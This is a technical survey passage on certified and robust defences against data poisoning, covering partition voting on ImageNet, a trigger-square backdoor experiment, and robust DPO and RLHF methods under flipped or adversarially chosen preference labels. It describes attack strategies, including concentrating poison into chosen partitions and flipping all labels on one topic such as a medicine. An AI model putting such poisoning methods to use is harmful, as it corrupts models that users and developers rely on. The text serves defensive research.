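*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) tested partition voting on ImageNet, a much harder task than MNIST or CIFAR-10. The experiments used all 1,281,167 training images and all 1,000 classes, with each image reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

They reduced the computation needed for prediction by shrinking the base models. In most neural networks, computation grows with the square of layer width, so dividing the width by √k cuts each model's computation by a factor of about k. Ideally, k narrow models would then classify an image as quickly as one wide model. The actual saving was smaller because the computation in some layers grows only in proportion to their width. One of these is the final layer, which is large when there are 1,000 classes.

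| Models | Layer width | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images | Accuracy with one guess | Accuracy with 100 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 5.3 hours | 13.6 seconds | 52.5% | 97.0% |
| 3 | 74 | 3.7 hours | 26.6 seconds | 35.9% | 92.7% |
| 4 | 64 | 3.3 hours | 29.9 seconds | 32.1% | 92.0% |
| 7 | 48 | 3.0 hours | 44.7 seconds | 26.0% | 88.7% |
| 9 | 42 | 2.9 hours | 56.0 seconds | 23.6% | 86.9% |
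| 16 | 32 | 2.9 hours | 77.9 seconds | 18.3% | 83.2% |

All the ensembles trained faster than the single model, but 16 models took almost six times as long to classify the images.

The loss of accuracy is a more serious problem. Even when three models all agree, their vote can certify at most one insertion or deletion, and obtaining this small guarantee lowers accuracy by 16.6 percentage points. Sixteen models can certify at most eight insertions or deletions in a training set of 1.28 million images, and their vote is wrong on more than four images in five.

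The narrower layers explain little of this loss. A single model of width 64 reached 50.7% accuracy when trained on all the images, compared with 32.1% for a vote among four models of the same width. The main cause was probably the lack of data, although the base models may also have needed longer training. Wang and Feizi trained for 20 passes through the data, so a model with a quarter of the images presumably took about a quarter as many training steps.

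#### Choosing the number of partitions

Wang and Feizi suggest limiting the number of partitions, k, to the "data-to-complexity ratio". This is essentially N/n from the lethal dose conjecture, where N is the size of the training set and n is the number of examples a model needs to reach the accuracy the defender wants. If a model needs 100,000 images, for example, ImageNet has enough for about 12 partitions. A defender can check a value of k by training one base model on 1/k of the data, which took about 0.2 hours for k = 16.

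The rule assumes that a vote among weak classifiers cannot be much more accurate than the classifiers themselves. This is too pessimistic for MNIST, where the vote was far more accurate. On ImageNet, voting among 16 models raised accuracy only from 10.9% to 18.3%.

An easier task allows more partitions. A defender who can accept losing ten percentage points of accuracy could use seven partitions if the system gets 100 guesses, but even three would be too many if it gets only one. The newest certificates may do better on large datasets, but the 2026 image experiments by Rose and Oprea and by Mohgaonkar and colleagues still used small benchmarks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10.

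#### Why voting stops attacks beyond the certified radius

Voting can also weaken attacks much larger than its certificate covers. Wang and Feizi tested a simple backdoor by adding a black square to the centre of some training images and relabelling them all as one class. The attack succeeded on a test image if adding the square made the model predict that class.

| Size of the square | Poisoned images | Success against one model | Success against 16 models |
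|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels | 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 1,281 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| 1 pixel | 1,281 | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| 1 pixel | 3,843 | 80.9% | 2.1% |

Splitting the data reduces the number of poisoned images in each partition but hardly changes their proportion. With 1,281 poisoned images and 16 partitions, each model trains on about 80 of them. A model may memorise these without learning to respond to the square in new images. Wang and Feizi call it poisoning overfitting when an attack becomes less successful as the dataset shrinks, even though the poisoned proportion stays the same.

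Splitting the data should protect against backdoors that need a roughly constant number of poisoned examples, like those in the experiments with 250 documents, though it would not help against an attack whose success depended only on the proportion of poisoned examples. The large square shows that the protection disappears once each partition contains enough poisoned examples.

The attack in these tests also spread its poisoned images at random. An attacker who knew how the defender assigned images to partitions could concentrate the poisoned ones in just enough partitions to win the vote. Wang and Feizi make this harder by choosing the hash function's weights at random, which helps if the defender keeps the weights secret.

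### Learning from flipped preferences

Developers often fine-tune language models on human preferences. An annotator sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like that one. If someone flips the label, training pushes the model towards the worse answer instead.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first fits a reward model that predicts these preferences, then trains the language model to get a high reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. For each pair, let h be the increase in the log-probability of the preferred answer since the start of training, minus the increase for the other answer. The DPO loss is

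L = −log σ(βh), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

where β is a constant that controls how far the model moves from its starting point. The loss is small when the preferred answer has gained much more than the other one.

#### A loss that corrects for random flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each preference is flipped at random with a known probability q, which is less than ½. If L is the loss for the observed preference and L′ is the loss for the opposite one, they train on

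((1 − q)L − qL′)/(1 − 2q).

Subtracting some of L′ cancels the average effect of the flips. Suppose the true preference has a loss of 0.2, the opposite one has a loss of 1.7, and q = 0.1. The corrected loss is 0.0125 if the label is right and 1.8875 if it is flipped. Since the label is right 90% of the time, the corrected loss averages 0.2, the same as on clean data. The ordinary DPO loss would average 0.35.

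Conservative DPO, an earlier method, adds qL′ instead of subtracting it and does not divide by 1 − 2q. In this example its average is 0.47, which is further from the clean loss than the ordinary loss is. It also shrinks each training update, while the corrected loss enlarges it. Updates on flipped pairs therefore do more harm under the corrected loss, but updates on correct pairs are more common and outweigh them on average.

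The correction gives the right average loss for any model, but a guarantee about the trained model requires further assumptions. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring an answer depends on the difference between the two answers' rewards. They also assume a log-linear policy, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to e^(θ·φ). Here φ is a fixed list of d features of the prompt and answer, and training changes only the weights θ.

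If the answers in the n training pairs are varied enough to cover every direction in the feature space, the trained policy's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount of order

√(d/n)/(1 − 2q),

ignoring other constants. More data can therefore make the shortfall as small as the defender likes. Random flips increase the number of pairs needed by a factor of 1/(1 − 2q)², which is about 1.6 for a flip rate of 10% and 25 for a rate of 40%.

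Chowdhury and colleagues connect this result to language models by treating the last layer's weights as θ and the earlier layers' output as φ. When training also changes the earlier layers, their bound includes a term that does not shrink with more data.

Even training only the last layer of a model that generates one token at a time does not fit the theory exactly. The theory requires the two answers to a prompt to share a normalising constant, which cancels. A language model normalises its probabilities separately at each token, and these constants do not cancel because they differ between the answers and depend on θ.

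#### How the correction performs

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs, 40% of them flipped. The corrected loss achieved an average reward of 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean data. On the flipped data, ordinary DPO averaged 0.88 and conservative DPO averaged 0.83.

Another experiment used real preferences about helpful and harmless answers, with an unknown error rate, and q = 0.1 worked best. With Llama-2-7b, the corrected loss improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO. The result is encouraging for a model with 7 billion parameters, but GPT-4 judged the answers and the results have no error bars.

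Later experiments were less favourable. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports tests on safety preferences with up to 30% of the labels randomly flipped. The corrected loss slowed the decline in performance, but the decline was still noticeable at the higher flip rates.

A single flip rate is also unrealistic if annotators make more mistakes on difficult pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore proposes a loss in which the flip probability varies between examples.

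An attacker can exploit the assumption of random flips. Suppose 2% of the pairs concern a particular medicine, and the attacker flips all of them. The overall flip rate is only 2%, but every label about that medicine is wrong. The corrected loss is based on the assumption that most of those labels are right, and its larger updates push the model towards the wrong answers slightly harder than ordinary DPO would.

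### When an attacker chooses the flips

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, allow an attacker to inspect the dataset and relabel any fraction α of the pairs. They assume either a linear reward model or a log-linear policy. Both cases reduce to logistic regression, in which each input is the difference between two answers' features and the label records which answer won. A policy that chooses the answer with the highest estimated reward has an average reward at most 2‖θ̂ − θ‖ below the best, where θ̂ is the estimated parameter vector and θ is the true one.

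An attacker who controls a fixed fraction of the labels can cause some error that more data cannot remove, as in mean estimation. For random flips, Zhou and colleagues prove an error rate of 1/√n and compare it with the 1/n^¼ rate of Chowdhury and colleagues. That slower rate applies when the training answers do not cover the whole feature space. With full coverage, Chowdhury and colleagues also get 1/√n.

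Zhou and colleagues also show that adding random noise to labels for privacy makes an attack harder to resist if the attacker acts after the noise is added. For example, flipping each label with a probability of 25% halves the signal in the genuine labels. The learner has to double the signal to compensate, which also doubles the influence of the attacker's labels. If the attacker acts first, the noise weakens the attacker's labels too.

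Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, consider an attacker who can also change the features. They call this Huber's model, but their attacker inspects the data and alters any fraction ε of the pairs, which is ε-contamination. Their method filters the features, then alternates between fitting a reward model and keeping the fraction 1 − ε of pairs that fit it best. It then finds a policy using a reinforcement learning algorithm that tolerates corrupted data.

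The shortfall in reward grows almost in proportion to ε if the data cover all the features well, and as √ε or ε^¼ under weaker assumptions. However, the other factors in these bounds are large. With the remaining constants set to one, the √ε bound for a task with 10 steps and 100 features is 10,000 at ε = 1%, although the total reward cannot exceed 100.

Mandal and colleagues assume that rewards and the effects of actions are linear functions of known features. They tested their methods only in a simulated grid world and left fine-tuning language models to future work. Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the earlier results either were suboptimal or had gaps in their proofs. Mandal and colleagues issued a revised version of their paper in July 2026.

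#### Removing the most influential pairs

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) gives a guarantee for DPO in terms of the number of flips. In a log-linear policy, flipping a pair's label changes its gradient by β times the difference between the two answers' features. The size of this change does not depend on the label or the current parameters. A defender who expects at most K flips can therefore rank the pairs by how much damage a flip could do, remove the top K, and train on the rest.

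Suppose there are 10,000 pairs and K = 100. Flipping one of the 100 most influential pairs could change its gradient by 0.2, and flipping any other pair could change its gradient by at most 0.05. Without a defence, an attacker could shift the average gradient by up to 0.002. After the removal, the attacker's flips can shift it by about 0.0005. But removing 100 mostly genuine pairs can also shift the average by up to 0.0025, so the total bound is 0.003.

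The bound that a defender can compute in advance is therefore worse than the bound for doing nothing, whatever the dataset, because it includes the full influence of every removed pair. Yang and colleagues also give a sharper bound based on the actual effect of removing the pairs, but calculating that effect requires the clean labels. They say their theorem does not rank methods. In their experiments, removal helped most when the attacker concentrated on the most influential pairs.

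To bound the change in the trained parameters, Yang and colleagues divide the gradient bound by the curvature of the loss, which can be very small. Penalising large changes from the starting parameters increases the curvature, but also moves the solution away from the one that clean data would give.

#### Other settings

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) covers learners that collect preferences as they go. The attacker sees each true label before deciding whether to flip it, and the learner knows the maximum number of flips.

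*SquareχPO* (2025) drops the linear assumption and studies general classes of models under Huber label corruption. Its squared loss has a fixed maximum for each pair, which limits the effect of a flipped label, whereas the DPO loss is unbounded. But a result about the best-fitting model in a large class does not guarantee that ordinary neural network training will find that model.

### What applies to a full-size language model

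The main guarantees for preference learning apply to simplified models:

| Method | Corruption covered | Model covered | Quantity bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Random flips at a known rate | Log-linear policy | Shortfall in average reward |
| Zhou and colleagues | Any fraction α of the labels | Linear reward or log-linear policy | Shortfall in average reward |
| Mandal and colleagues | Any fraction ε of the pairs, including features | Linear rewards and effects of actions | Shortfall in average reward |
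| Yang and colleagues | Any K flips | Log-linear policy within a bounded region | Distance from the policy trained on clean data |

None of these researchers certifies that a particular answer from a full-size language model would stay the same if some preference labels in its training data were flipped. The corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels on average for a network of any size, but only if the flips are random, and this does not bound how well the trained model performs.

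Partition voting could in principle provide a certificate, because its proof holds for any deterministic learner. A defender would start with a trusted pre-trained model, fine-tune k copies on separate partitions of the data, and have them vote on each token. If every token in an answer has a certified radius of at least r, inserting or deleting up to r training examples cannot change the answer, because each winning token stays the same and the copies therefore see the same preceding text at every step.

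Covering 250 inserted examples would require 500 copies of the model, so a dataset of 10,000 preference pairs would leave only 20 for each copy. Generating a 500-token answer would take 250,000 model evaluations instead of 500. The certificate would cover only the fine-tuning data, so the defender would have to trust the pre-training data.

Certifying only a linear reward model trained on features from a fixed, trusted language model would take much less computation. If the defender lists the two answers in an order that does not depend on the label, each preference becomes a binary label on a fixed input. The defender could then use label smoothing or ScaLabelCert to prove that the reward model would still score one answer above another after, say, 50 label flips. The proof would not extend to a language model later trained with that reward, because flips that leave one comparison unchanged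 could still change many other rewards used in training.
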